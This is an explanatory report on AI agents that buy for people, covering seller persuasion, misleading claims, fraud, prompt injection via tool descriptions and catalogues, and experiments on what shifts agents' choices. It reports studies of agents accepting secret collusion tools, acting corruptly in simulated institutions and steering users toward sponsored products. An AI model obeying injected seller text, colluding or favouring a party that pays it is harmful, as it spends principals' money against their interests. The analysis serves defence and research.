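# AI agents as buyers: how sellers can manipulate them and which controls help

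## How AI agents buy, and what sellers can influence

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can act as well as answer. It searches websites, calls other programs, fills in forms and, increasingly, makes payments. A buyer agent chooses, orders or pays for something on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, and spends the principal's money. Purchases range from groceries and televisions to software tools, which are programs an agent can call to get data or carry out an action, often for a fee per use.

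A listing is everything about an offer that reaches the agent, such as its name, description, price, ratings and badges. Sellers who used to write listings for people now have a reason to write them for models, and they can also use a model to write them. A seller agent is an AI system that writes listings, answers questions or bargains for a seller. Generative engine optimization means writing content so that AI systems select or recommend it more often. It is named after search engine optimization, the older practice of optimizing web pages for search engines.

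Meta, OpenAI and Google brought buyer agents to consumers in the autumn of 2026. Meta was first, launching its personal agent Muse in September (Axios, 2026, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*). Two weeks later, Muse topped Apple's App Store (CBS News, *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*). Muse pays through Link, a checkout product from the payments company Stripe. Stripe says more than 1 million businesses accept Link, and it issues a single-use card for purchases elsewhere. OpenAI's Dots, assistants inside ChatGPT that look for useful tasks unprompted, reached Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Plus users in the United States also got Wallet, which completes purchases inside ChatGPT once the user approves them (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Google opened its Universal Cart, which gathers items from several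 retailers, to US users on 15 October (Ganapathy, 2026, *An intelligent new shopping cart*). The cart also takes payment inside Google Search and the Gemini app (Constantin, 2026, *Google launches Universal Cart in the US*).

For consumer goods, AI still mostly advises and a person buys. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to retail sites rose 91% from a year earlier. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that although more than half of shoppers used AI to choose products, agents placed only about one order in 6,150. OpenAI's earlier attempt at agent buying, Instant Checkout, made frequent errors and charged a fee that put merchants off, and the company retired it in March (Fortune, 2026). Agents' purchases of tools that charge per use are harder to count. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a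 survey of security in this area, describes payment systems already operating for such tools. It also cites an unaudited figure of over $3 million in payments between agents on a single platform, without any escrow or verification. The sums are small, but these are the purchases a person is least likely to check individually.

### One purchase, from need to reorder

Suppose a small retailer asks an agent to find the bestseller rank of a rival's product on Amazon, and the agent has to pay for a tool that can fetch it. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a test market from such tools. It holds ten products from the Apify store, where vendors charge for data tools per use: two scrapers (programs that collect data from web pages) for product pages, three for search results, two for bestseller lists and two for reviews, plus a database of seller contacts. The vendors present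 all ten as Amazon data tools, but four could not answer any of the researchers' 360 questions.

A purchase begins with a need, which the agent receives as text. The retailer writes the request, and the agent's operator (the company that runs it) adds standing instructions and whatever the agent has stored about the user. Somebody else will settle anything the principal leaves open. In the mock shop that Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, the standard request named a type of product and told the agent to use its best judgement, so the choice depended on the listings and the model's habits. Sometimes the operator's software also identifies the need. OpenAI gives the example of a Dot that detects a $300 price cut on a television bought weeks earlier and prepares a refund request.

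The agent next searches for offers, a stage where the marketplace has most of the power. The marketplace decides which offers to return, in what order and with which badges. An agent that takes only the first ten results will never consider the eleventh. Sellers can influence this stage through their wording and the extra data they supply. According to *Shopping Protocols for AI Agents*, Google lets retailers submit answers to common questions about a product, as well as matching accessories and alternatives, which may make its AI services more likely to mention the retailer.

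At the selection stage, the agent compares the listings it is shown. In the tool marketplace, each vendor sets a price and writes a description of at most 300 characters. The marketplace sets the position and any "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick" tag, and publishes ratings and usage counts that other buyers generate. The operator also influences selection by choosing the model that compares the listings. When Allouah and colleagues replaced a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market share moved substantially between products even though no seller had changed a listing, and the model's preference for the bottom row of the page became a preference for the top row.

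Agents often don't bargain, because most tools have a posted price. When they do, each side uses the other's messages as evidence, and the seller controls its opening offer, its arguments and what it discloses. Mao and colleagues describe the Agent Commerce Protocol, a set of rules for trade between agents that requires both parties to sign a record of the agreed terms before any money moves.

To place the order, the agent sends a structured request that specifies the tool, the product identifier and the options, using a form the seller designed. Tang and colleagues wrote each input by hand and switched on every optional output. An agent working quickly might leave some outputs off and pay for a record that lacks the rank. An agent can also reason correctly but send the wrong instruction, for example by converting units incorrectly.

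An agent can request and pay for a tool in the same exchange. Under x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase started, the agent requests the data and the seller's server replies with the web's standard code for "payment required" and machine-readable payment instructions. The agent then pays and repeats the request. The seller sets the price, while the principal and the operator limit what the agent can spend, either by approving each purchase or in advance through a mandate, a signed record of what the agent may buy, from whom and up to what amount. Meta requires a separate approval for each purchase that Muse makes, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Wallet users confirm the item, the total and the card every time, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI向全球ChatGPT Plus用户推送智能体Dots* (2026). Approving each purchase protects against a wrong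 amount but does less against a bad choice, because the person may never have seen the alternatives.

The seller controls everything in the data record that the agent receives. The agent can easily tell whether the record contains the rank, the product without the rank, no product, or an error message. But a wrong rank in the correct format looks just like a right one, and the agent has nothing to compare it with unless it pays a second tool. Some systems hold the money in escrow while another agent evaluates the delivery, which helps only if that evaluator is reliable.

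Ratings come after a purchase, and the marketplace decides what to collect and show. A count of how often agents selected a tool includes mistaken selections. Sellers can influence this information too. Mao and colleagues point out that one party can create many agent identities and use them to manipulate a reputation system or to trade with itself.

When the retailer wants another ranking next week, a typical agent starts a new session and reads the ten descriptions from scratch. If the operator has given the agent a memory, it may carry over the result of the last purchase and any text that a seller managed to get stored there.

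The operator is involved in nearly all of these stages and has its own interests. Meta plans to earn money from Muse through transaction fees and subscriptions, Sunny K S reported in *Meta's Muse AI*. Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, cite a study from the University of Washington and Princeton in which most models, when given advertising incentives, recommended sponsored products over identical alternatives, even at double the price. The study is not evidence that Muse or Dots steer anyone today. Owens and Law also quote Walmart's chief executive, who told investors that shoppers who used the company's assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who did not. Part of that gap may exist because people with long shopping lists are more likely to use an assistant.

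### Persuasion, misleading claims, fraud and prompt injection

A seller can use the listing, the bargaining messages and the delivered goods in different ways, and it matters which one the seller is using.

Honest persuasion gives the buyer true information in the most attractive form. For example, a vendor whose scraper returns the bestseller rank might open its description with that feature because it guesses that buyers ask for it. This shifts the agent's choice, probably for the better.

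A vendor makes a misleading claim if it adds "full specification table" to the description of a tool that collects search results and returns only a few basic fields. Tang and colleagues call a claim unsupported when the seller's own evidence, in their case a sample record of the tool's output, contradicts it. They distinguish unsupported claims from inaccurate ones. A field may appear in the sample record but be missing for most products, so a vendor who relies on the sample can be wrong without being dishonest. The buyer loses the same money in both cases, but better information prevents only the honest mistake.

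In fraud, the seller takes payment for one thing and knowingly delivers another, or nothing. A vendor who sells live ranks but returns last month's numbers under today's date commits product substitution, which means delivering something different from or worse than what the buyer ordered and paid for. Legally, a misleading claim can be part of a fraud, but for the buyer the two differ in when the evidence appears. A cheap trial call will expose a missing specification table, while stale ranks come to light only if somebody checks them against Amazon.

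In a prompt injection, the seller places text in material the agent reads, and the agent takes it for an instruction. The attack does not depend on what the agent believes about the product. For example, the seller of a tool might use its description to order the agent to disregard all other tools and call this one. Mao and colleagues list news feeds, the names of digital tokens, the memo fields of transactions and messages from other agents as other places for such text. The data a tool returns can also carry it, in which case the attack arrives after the first payment and targets the next one.

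The line between advertising and prompt injection is unclear. A person would take "Always use this tool first for Amazon questions" as ordinary sales talk and ignore it. Whether it is an injection depends on what the agent does with it, so the same sentence can be harmless to one model and determine another's choice.

### Why a software buyer differs from a human one

A person who buys data for a company can ask for a demonstration, call a previous customer or notice when a salesperson avoids a question. An agent choosing from a list of tools has only a few hundred characters of text to go on, which the vendor can write at no cost. Some shopping agents view the page as an image. When Allouah and colleagues instead gave their agents a plain ranked list of product data, a product's position still had strong effects on the agents' choices, so image processing can't fully explain this weakness.

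An agent also applies the same decision rule repeatedly. Copies of one model behave much more alike than human customers, who differ in taste and in which sales tricks work on them. Allouah and colleagues found that when choosing from the same set of fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 picked one particular Fitbit 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it only about 25% of the time. If many principals rely on one model, a phrase that sways the model affects all their purchases at once. Mao and colleagues raise the same worry about financial markets, where agents built on similar models may react together to a planted signal while each stays within its own spending limit.

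Human buyers remember who sold them a useless product, and many sellers behave decently because they fear losing the next order. An agent that starts every task in a new session has no record of who cheated it before. Operators are starting to add memory. Muse, The Paypers reported, retains what users mention in conversation and can draw up a shopping list from a saved recipe. It is unclear whether such memory also keeps a useful record of bad sellers, and a false claim stored there lasts longer than one in a single listing.

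Perhaps the largest difference from selling to people is that a seller can test its listings on the buyer in advance. To measure what sways a model, Allouah and colleagues generated 500 random versions of a results page for each of eight product categories, varying positions, prices, ratings and tags. Human shoppers would not sit through all 4,000 pages. A seller with access to the same model can privately try thousands of wordings and publish only the most effective one, so the marketplace sees a single ordinary edit to a description. Operators and principals can run such tests too, before they trust an agent with money, and an operator who corrects a weakness corrects it for every purchase the model makes. But the seller has to find only one weakness they missed, and can search again with each new version of the model.

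## Procurement fraud among human buyers, and which schemes carry over

Procurement is the buying that an organisation does for its own use. The employees who do it spend somebody else's money, as a buyer agent does, and dishonest suppliers have long exploited this. Some schemes depend on a corrupt insider, someone on the buyer's side who helps the seller and takes a share. Others need only a dishonest seller, and these carry over most easily to AI buyers.

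### How each scheme makes money

The US Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (DOD OIG) publishes a list of procurement fraud schemes. It takes many of its definitions from the International Anti-Corruption Resource Center in Washington, whose own guide, *The Most Common Procurement Fraud Schemes and their Primary Red Flags*, also gives the main warning signs.

Fraud can begin before any seller has made an offer. An employee can rig a specification by writing requirements so narrow that only one supplier qualifies. Suppose a company needs ordinary laptops, but its request specifies a weight and a set of ports that only one model has. That model's maker can then charge far more than it could against competitors. A typical warning sign is a request that reads like the winner's product sheet. Specifications that are too broad can also enable fraud, according to DOD OIG, because they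 admit an unqualified supplier and leave room to raise the price later through contract changes.

In bid rigging, companies that should compete agree in advance who will win. The OECD's *Guidelines for Fighting Bid Rigging in Public Procurement* (2025), from an organisation of mostly rich countries, describe four common forms:

- Cover bidding: the other companies submit bids that are too high or contain unacceptable terms, so that the contest looks real.
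- Bid suppression: they stay away or withdraw their bids.
- Bid rotation: they take turns at winning.
- Market allocation: they divide up customers or regions.

The buyer pays for all of this through a higher price. Pachnou (2026), an OECD competition official, estimates the increase at 20% or more. On a job that would cost $100,000 under honest competition, that leaves the cartel at least $20,000 to share. The winner can pay the losers through subcontracts or through invoices for work that nobody did. Each member could still gain by undercutting the rest, so cartels commonly monitor their members and punish cheats. The OECD guidelines list warning signs such as identical spelling mistakes in rival bids, files with the same author, and companies that always bid but never win. They also caution that none of these signs is proof, since a company may skip a tender simply because it has too much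 work.

A kickback is a payment from a supplier to the person who helped it win the contract. The International Anti-Corruption Resource Center says kickbacks are usually 5% to 20% of the contract's value in large international development projects. The supplier recovers the money by charging more or delivering less. In a conflict of interest, the buyer's employee may secretly own part of the supplier and profit without any separate payment. The OECD pointed out in 2026 that corruption and bid rigging often overlap. An insider at the buyer can help a cartel by keeping other bidders out.

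Many organisations require a manager's approval or competing bids above a certain amount. If the limit is $10,000, an employee can buy $27,000 worth of furniture in three orders of $9,000. Splitting the order doesn't earn the employee anything by itself, but it avoids a reviewer who might have questioned the price or supplier.

After the buyer places an order, the supplier can cheat on delivery. In product substitution, it charges for the specified product but sends a cheaper one, such as used parts sold as new. In short delivery, it charges for 1,000 units and ships 950. Neither scheme requires an insider, though a supplier may bribe an inspector to reduce the risk of getting caught.

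Billing is the last opportunity for fraud. A supplier acting alone can invoice for something it never delivered, charge more than the agreed price or send the same invoice twice. Bills can also come from a shell vendor, a company that exists only on paper. Usually an employee creates the shell vendor and approves its bills, but an outsider can also try to bill through one where controls are weak. The International Anti-Corruption Resource Center explains that shell vendors normally claim to sell services or consumables because nobody can go to a storeroom and count those.

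### What investigators found in 2,402 cases

The most detailed recent figures come from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest edition of the *Report to the Nations* by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). Occupational fraud is fraud by a person against the organisation they work for. Between July and September 2025, ACFE asked certified examiners to describe the largest such case each had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Of 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable, covering 143 countries and territories.

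The median case lasted 12 months and cost $104,000. A few very large cases raised the average loss to $1,457,000. The table lists the schemes closest to purchasing and payment. Their shares overlap because one case can involve several schemes.

| Scheme, as ACFE groups them | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption, including kickbacks, conflicts of interest and bid rigging | 45% | $150,000 | 12 months |
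| Billing, including shell vendors and false or inflated invoices | 21% | $90,000 | 14 months |
| Tampering with cheques and electronic payments | 10% | $114,000 | 13 months |
| Theft or misuse of goods and other non-cash assets | 23% | $75,000 | 12 months |
| False or inflated expense claims | 13% | $36,000 | 18 months |

ACFE gives no separate figures for product substitution, short delivery or split orders, but it does break cases down by department. Purchasing staff were the main culprits in 118 cases, with a median loss of $120,000. Of these cases, 83% involved corruption and 30% involved billing schemes. Fraud led to much larger losses when people colluded. The median loss was $55,000 for one person acting alone, $324,000 for three or more people, and $240,000 when a vendor was among the accomplices.

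People detected most of these frauds. Tips exposed 43% of them, internal audits 15% and management reviews 13%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Automated transaction monitoring exposed only about 3% of cases, though it found them after a median of seven months. Frauds caught within six months had a median loss of $40,000, compared with $1,115,000 for those that lasted more than five years.

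Examiners surveyed by ACFE named a lack of internal controls as the main contributing weakness in a third of cases, the overriding of existing controls in 19%, and a lack of management review in 18%. Organisations that analysed their own data for signs of fraud had a median loss of $70,000, against $150,000 for those that did not. ACFE's comparison can't establish how much of that gap the analysis caused, because organisations that pay for data analysis probably also have better accounts and more auditors.

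A more basic limitation is that the survey covers only detected frauds. The 12-month median therefore leaves out frauds that are still running, which may last much longer. Tips exposed 43% of the detected frauds, but this is little guide to how many frauds tips miss. The survey also asks each examiner for their largest case, which pushes the reported losses upwards. ACFE reports an estimate that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud, but this is the examiners' opinion and was not calculated from the cases.

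ACFE's definition of occupational fraud excludes suppliers who cheat a customer without inside help, and this is its most important gap for AI buyers. Official investigations do cover such suppliers. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, counted alleged and adjudicated defence procurement fraud cases closed in fiscal years 2015 to 2021. The totals ranged from 444 at the Naval Criminal Investigative Service to 1,165 at the Defense Criminal Investigative Service. These counts depend on how many investigators each service has and what they look for, so they don't give a rate of supplier fraud either.

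### Which schemes work on a buyer agent

The table matches each scheme to its nearest counterpart when software does the buying. The third column concerns the traditional scheme.

| Stage | Scheme | Insider needed with human buyers? | Counterpart with a buyer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Tailored specification | Usually | An assistant asks about the feature on which a favoured product excels |
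| Offers | Bid rigging | No, but one helps | Seller agents collude, or one seller poses as several |
| Selection | Kickback or conflict of interest | Yes | Commission to the operator, or a training score that a seller can influence |
| Approval | Split orders | Usually | Many small payments, each within the agent's limit |
| Delivery | Product substitution or short delivery | No | Stale, invented or incomplete data |
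| Payment | False, inflated or duplicate invoice | No | A charge for a failed or repeated call |
| Payment | Shell vendor | Usually | A new seller identity with no real service behind it |

Misrepresentation carries over completely to AI buyers, because it doesn't require anyone on the buyer's side to take part. The World Bank defines a fraudulent practice as an act or omission that knowingly or recklessly misleads somebody to gain a benefit or avoid an obligation. A vendor who advertises a specification table that its tool never returns is committing the same kind of fraud as a contractor who submits false credentials or test results.

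Product substitution probably gets easier when the product is data, because the usual warning signs are physical, such as odd packaging, a wrong part number or early failure. Last month's bestseller rank, sold as current, has none of these. Short delivery is also hard to spot, because a search that returns 80 of 100 sellers looks complete to an agent that can't know the total. The change is smaller for a physical product such as a television, since a person still opens the box.

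How a seller can bill falsely depends on how the agent pays. Under a protocol such as x402, where payment comes before delivery, a seller can't send a bill weeks later for an order that never existed. But it can take the money, return an error and collect again when the agent retries. A company that lets an agent process ordinary invoices can still be billed for orders that never existed. The traditional defence is a three-way match, which means paying only when the order, the record of receipt and the invoice agree. If the same agent writes all three records, one error about the delivery can make them agree.

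If a marketplace lets anyone register, it no longer takes an employee to create a shell vendor. An outsider can open an account, sell an empty service and return under another name once the ratings fall. Using several names at once also makes a kind of bid rigging possible without a cartel. One vendor could list a tool under five names, four of them overpriced, so that the fifth looks like a bargain. Because the vendor controls all five listings, it doesn't have to reach an agreement, divide the profits or stop members from cheating, as a real cartel does.

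Separate sellers might also collude through their agents. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered twelve language models tools for secret collusion in competitive games. Agents sometimes accepted a tool even while acknowledging that it was unfair, and how often they did so varied with their objectives and the wording of the offer. Because the experiment supplied the means of colluding, it can't establish how often seller agents would arrange a cartel themselves. Agent markets meet some of the conditions that the OECD guidelines associate with collusion, since many paid tools are simple, interchangeable, bought frequently and chosen largely on price. But the guidelines also associate collusion with few sellers and little new entry, and almost anyone can publish a tool.

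Some warning signs would also become less useful. Matching phrases and formatting in rival bids suggest that the same person wrote them, but honest competitors who use the same language model may produce similar text without any contact.

A marketplace and its sellers can harm the buyer without any agreement between them. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes a marketplace that gives its best positions to the highest-bidding sellers, while sellers learn which wording wins orders. If the agent favours products near the top and is easily swayed by that wording, the marketplace and the sellers both profit from these weaknesses, even if neither knows they exist. Existing rules against bid rigging may not cover this, because bid rigging requires companies to conspire.

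An assistant's questions can favor a product much as tailored specifications favor a bidder. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines a platform that profits from one product and asks the user about an attribute on which that product excels. Suppose the sponsored headphones have the longest battery life. The assistant asks how much battery life matters, the user truthfully says "a lot", and comfort never comes up. The system that makes the final recommendation can then follow the recorded preferences and still pick the worse pair. The study is a stress test with synthetic shoppers, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure harm to real ones.

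### Who could take a kickback?

A kickback requires a recipient who gains from it at the principal's expense. An agent has no bank account of its own, and the money in any digital wallet it controls normally belongs to the principal. A seller who paid into that wallet would in effect be giving the principal a discount.

The agent's operator is the most obvious substitute for a purchasing officer with a conflict of interest. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) names payment per completed action and revenue sharing as the closest existing pricing models for AI recommendations. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a platform that hosts two products, earns commission on both and can let its AI shoppers consider a third product sold elsewhere. Including it may give consumers a better choice, but it can cost the platform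 commission. The platform's incentive therefore resembles that of a purchasing officer who owns shares in two of the three bidders.

A commission can be a kickback, but insurance brokers and travel agents have long earned commissions legally. If an operator discloses its fees, the principal can allow for them. The operator's incentives also depend on whether all sellers pay the same rate. If every seller pays 5%, the operator has no reason to favour one over another when their prices are equal, though it still gains when the agent buys more or chooses something more expensive. If one seller pays 15% and the rest pay nothing, the operator has the same motive as a bribed employee. The International Anti-Corruption Resource Center lists fees and commissions as forms of bribe, even when the recipient supposedly provided a service in return.

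*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues for keeping general assistants separate from sales agents. A general assistant comparing several brands has no reason to protect one merchant's revenue, and a merchant that wants a salesperson should run its own agent and disclose its purpose. This division is sensible, but it gets harder to maintain once the assistant's operator earns money from completed sales, as Meta plans to do with Muse.

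A seller might also influence what the model learns to prefer. Operators can train an agent on a score, perhaps based on completed tasks or user ratings. One seller's tool might always return a tidy record, inventing one when it finds nothing, while an honest competitor's tool returns "not found". If the score counts tidy records as successes, training will push the agent towards the dishonest tool. The seller then gets the preference a bribe would have bought, without paying the agent. This risk is inferred from how training works, not from a documented case. It applies only where a seller's output feeds into the score and nobody checks the answers.

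Whether a model would knowingly act as a corrupt insider is a separate question. Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, placed AI agents in simulated government institutions and had another model judge the transcripts for abuse of authority or corrupt exchanges. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge found such conduct in none of the runs under one structure of government and in 60% under another. The figure was 100% for one small Qwen model under all three structures tested. The percentages suggest that many combinations of model and structure had only ten or so runs, and newer models have since replaced those tested. Still, the results give some reason to expect an agent's honesty to depend on how much authority it has and who oversees it. We can't infer from them whether an agent would take a real seller's offer, or what it would want in return.

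An employee can still take a kickback and write the agent's instructions, choose its approved vendors or ask it for an exception. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) includes a test of this kind of pressure, in which staff ask a company's procurement bot to favour a vendor that lacks a required certificate. In one message, the employee claims that a manager has approved the choice and will sort out the certificate later. A bribed employee could send the same message, and the agent's log would record it as a routine request from a colleague.

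### Small payments and missing witnesses

Approval limits may protect agents' principals less than they protect other buyers, because many agent purchases are small enough to avoid approval without anyone splitting a larger order. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical manufacturer whose agent can spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. A vendor plants an instruction in its catalogue to treat a competitor's quotes as unavailable, and the agent then buys at 20% above the market price forty times before the monthly review. If every order reached the limit, the manufacturer would overpay by about 8,300 rupees each time and 333,000 in total, and no order would need approval. A limit on total spending would cap the loss, but the agent could still overpay on every order until it reached that limit.

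Detection would change as well. ACFE's examiners found that 39% of culprits were living beyond their means and 17% were unusually close to a vendor or customer. Cases with that second sign had a median loss of $300,000. An agent shows neither sign, and it may have no colleague who wonders why the same vendor keeps winning. Vendors who lose orders can still complain, if they learn that a purchase took place. Agents can also leave a full record of the offers they saw and the reasons they gave for each choice, which human buyers rarely do. Auditors could compare those records with market prices every day, provided that the operator keeps them and lets the principal see them.

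## Experiments on single purchases: what shifts an agent's choice

Most evidence on what sways AI buyers comes from experiments, and most of these share one design. Researchers show an agent a few similar products, change one feature at random and repeat the choice many times. Suppose they toss a coin each time to decide which of two identical pairs of headphones to label a bestseller. If the agent picks the labelled pair 80% of the time, the label must be the cause, because nothing else differs systematically between the two pairs.

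The claim in this example is a cue, meaning a sentence, badge or framing added to a listing that may shift a choice though the product stays the same. The design measures a cue's effect on choices well, but the experiment ends once the agent has chosen. No headphones are delivered, so it doesn't test whether they work.

### A mock shop with eight products

Allouah and colleagues call their mock shop ACES (Agentic e-Commerce Simulator). It displays eight products of one type in two rows of four, and the agent picks one from a screenshot. The shop has no product pages, so the agent has to decide from the results page alone.

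The team first tested whether agents could follow simple instructions and spot a plainly better offer. The newest models it tested almost never failed when told to respect a budget or buy a particular colour or brand. They did worse without such instructions. When one of several otherwise identical products cost 1% less, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it in more than 63% of trials and GPT-4o in more than 25%. GPT-4.1, a later model, missed a slightly cheaper product about 9% of the time. When one product's rating was 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a different product in 28.7% of trials. Agents made fewer mistakes when the gaps in price or rating were larger.

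In the main experiment, the team varied everything at once and separated the effects with a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choice. Each product *j* gets a score *U*, to which its position, badges, price, rating and number of reviews all contribute. The probability that the agent picks it is

P(*j*) = exp(*U_j*) / [exp(*U_1*) + … + exp(*U_8*)]

Adding an amount *b* to one product's score therefore multiplies its odds by exp(*b*). For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.06, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. A product that the agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9. With the badge, the odds become 2.9 to 9, a probability of about 24%.

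The table gives the probability after each change, starting from 10% each time. The figures for the top row and the scarcity tag follow from the team's coefficients by the same arithmetic.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
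| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Only X Remaining" tag | No clear change | No clear change | 7.3% |

All three models preferred the top row, but their column preferences differed. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. A marketplace that sells its "best" position would therefore need to know which agent is shopping. Agents that bargain show a related first-proposal bias, a tendency to accept the first offer they receive.

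The "Sponsored" tag lowered sales with every model, but advertising can still raise sales overall. The experiment tested the tag separately from position, whereas a real advertiser buys both, and a place in the top row can add more sales than the tag loses.

Telling the agent to ignore position barely reduced the position effect. Also telling it to prioritise price made it more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" badge, but some of the position effect remained.

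The marketplace controls most of these features. To find out what a seller could achieve alone, Allouah and colleagues gave a second model the results page and each product's market share, and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The rewrites raised market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 18 of the 24 combinations of product type and model, the rewrite had no statistically significant effect, while in the other six it gained between 9 and 23.6 points. Chance alone might produce one or two significant results among 24, but not six gains of that size.

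In each test, only one seller rewrote its listing, and only once. If every seller did the same, some of the gains should cancel out, because market shares must add up to 100%. But a seller that tests many versions in private should gain more.

A later poster by Allouah and colleagues extends the experiments to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. As before, a sponsored tag makes a product less likely to be chosen, the marketplace's endorsement makes it more likely, and the effect of position depends on the model. Upgrades seem to have reduced mistakes, such as missing the cheapest item, more reliably than they have changed how models respond to tags and endorsements.

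### Are agents easier to sway than people?

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison with human shoppers, which ACES lacks. Its system, ABxLab, intercepts web pages and alters them before the agent receives them, so researchers can run experiments on an existing site without building a new one. The team, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran more than 80,000 experiments with 17 models in a realistic online shop. They changed prices, ratings and the order of products, and added nudges such as expert endorsements, popularity claims and scarcity warnings.

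Agents responded far more strongly than people to all of these influences. They treated a stated preference, such as a tight budget, almost as a hard rule. Cherep and colleagues conclude that the models follow simple, brittle rules of thumb.

A strong response to price or ratings isn't a defect in itself, though. A person who overlooks a lower price also counts as "less sensitive" in this comparison, and most people would want their agent to notice it. The nudges are better evidence of a weakness because they shifted agents' choices even between otherwise identical products.

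Position may be a partial exception to the rule that agents are easier to sway than people. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with field data on human consumers. Agents looked at more listings than people did, and a low rank reduced a listing's chance of inspection less. Listings in the middle fared worst. This is compatible with the ABxLab result because inspecting a product and choosing it are different steps. Opening one more listing takes an agent very little effort, so it may read further down the page and still favour the top listings when it decides.

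### Putting a price on a sentence

Counting how often a cue wins has a drawback. If two cues both win every trial, the count can't reveal which is stronger, or whether either would survive a price difference of a few cents. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, solved this by making the product with the cue more expensive until the agent gave up on it. Their procedure has five steps:

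1. Take two products with the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications. The team used six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines, priced from about $50 to $300.
2. Add the cue, a single sentence, to one product's description and ask the agent which of the two it would recommend.
3. Raise that product's price in steps: 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 and 26% above the other.
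4. At each step, ask 24 times per pair. The cue appears on each product equally often, and the product with the cue comes first in half the trials.
5. Find the premium at which the agent chooses the product with the cue only half the time.

That premium is the cue's price-equivalent. Let *g* be the premium as a share of the ordinary price, and let *S*(*g*) be the share of trials in which the agent picks the product with the cue. The price-equivalent is the smallest *g* for which *S*(*g*) ≤ ½. The team tested only some premiums, so it draws a straight line between neighbouring points. For example, if the product won 58% of trials at a 12% premium and 10% at an 18% premium, the line would cross 50% at a 13% premium.

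Testing one cue on one type of product takes 1,152 trials (6 pairs × 8 prices × 24 repetitions). The full audit included 113,472 trials.

The balancing in step 4, called counterbalancing, keeps the effect of a product's position from being mistaken for the effect of the cue. GPT-4o picked whichever product came first in 56.3% of trials, and in about 65% when the cue was weak. If the product with the cue had always come first, the cue would have seemed more persuasive than it was. Counterbalancing can also hide the fact that a model chooses almost entirely by position. The small model Llama-3.1-8B chose the first product about 97% of the time, so it picked the product with the cue about half the time, whatever the cue was. Because this could look as if the model had weighed the products carefully and not been swayed by the cue, the team left it out of its comparisons.

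#### A worked example

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product whose description included "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" in all 144 trials. The sentence has a price-equivalent of 12.9%, which means it offsets a price increase of that size. For $130 headphones, that is about $17, so the agent would be equally likely to choose the headphones with the claim at $147 or the same headphones without it at $130.

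The next table gives GPT-4o's results for several cues. The dollar column applies the headphone percentage to the $130 pair.

| Cue | Headphones | On a $130 pair | Coffee machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% | $1 | 1.1% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% | $2 | 1.8% |
| Bestseller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | $17 | 15.0% |
| Number one bestseller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | $28 | 21.4% |
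| Recommended by relevant experts | 19.8% | $26 | 21.6% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | $2 | 1.5% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 22.3% | $29 | Over 26% |
| A neutral factual sentence | 2.0% | $3 | 1.5% |

Six of the cues in the headphone tests won at least 95% of trials at equal prices. An experiment that used only equal prices would have made them look equally strong, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Even the neutral sentence won almost every time, because an agent choosing between identical products will use almost any difference to break the tie. Most of these preferences disappear when the preferred product costs a few dollars more.

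Ranking cues by win rate can also put them in the wrong order. The scarcity warning won 95% of trials at equal prices but was worth only $2. The statement that 9 out of 10 buyers keep the product won 72% of trials against its less flattering equivalent and was worth $29.

The endorsement's relevance to the product also mattered. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8% on headphones but only 1.9% on a coffee machine. GPT-4o's choices evidently depended on the meaning of the sentence, not just on the word "experts".

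#### Differences between models

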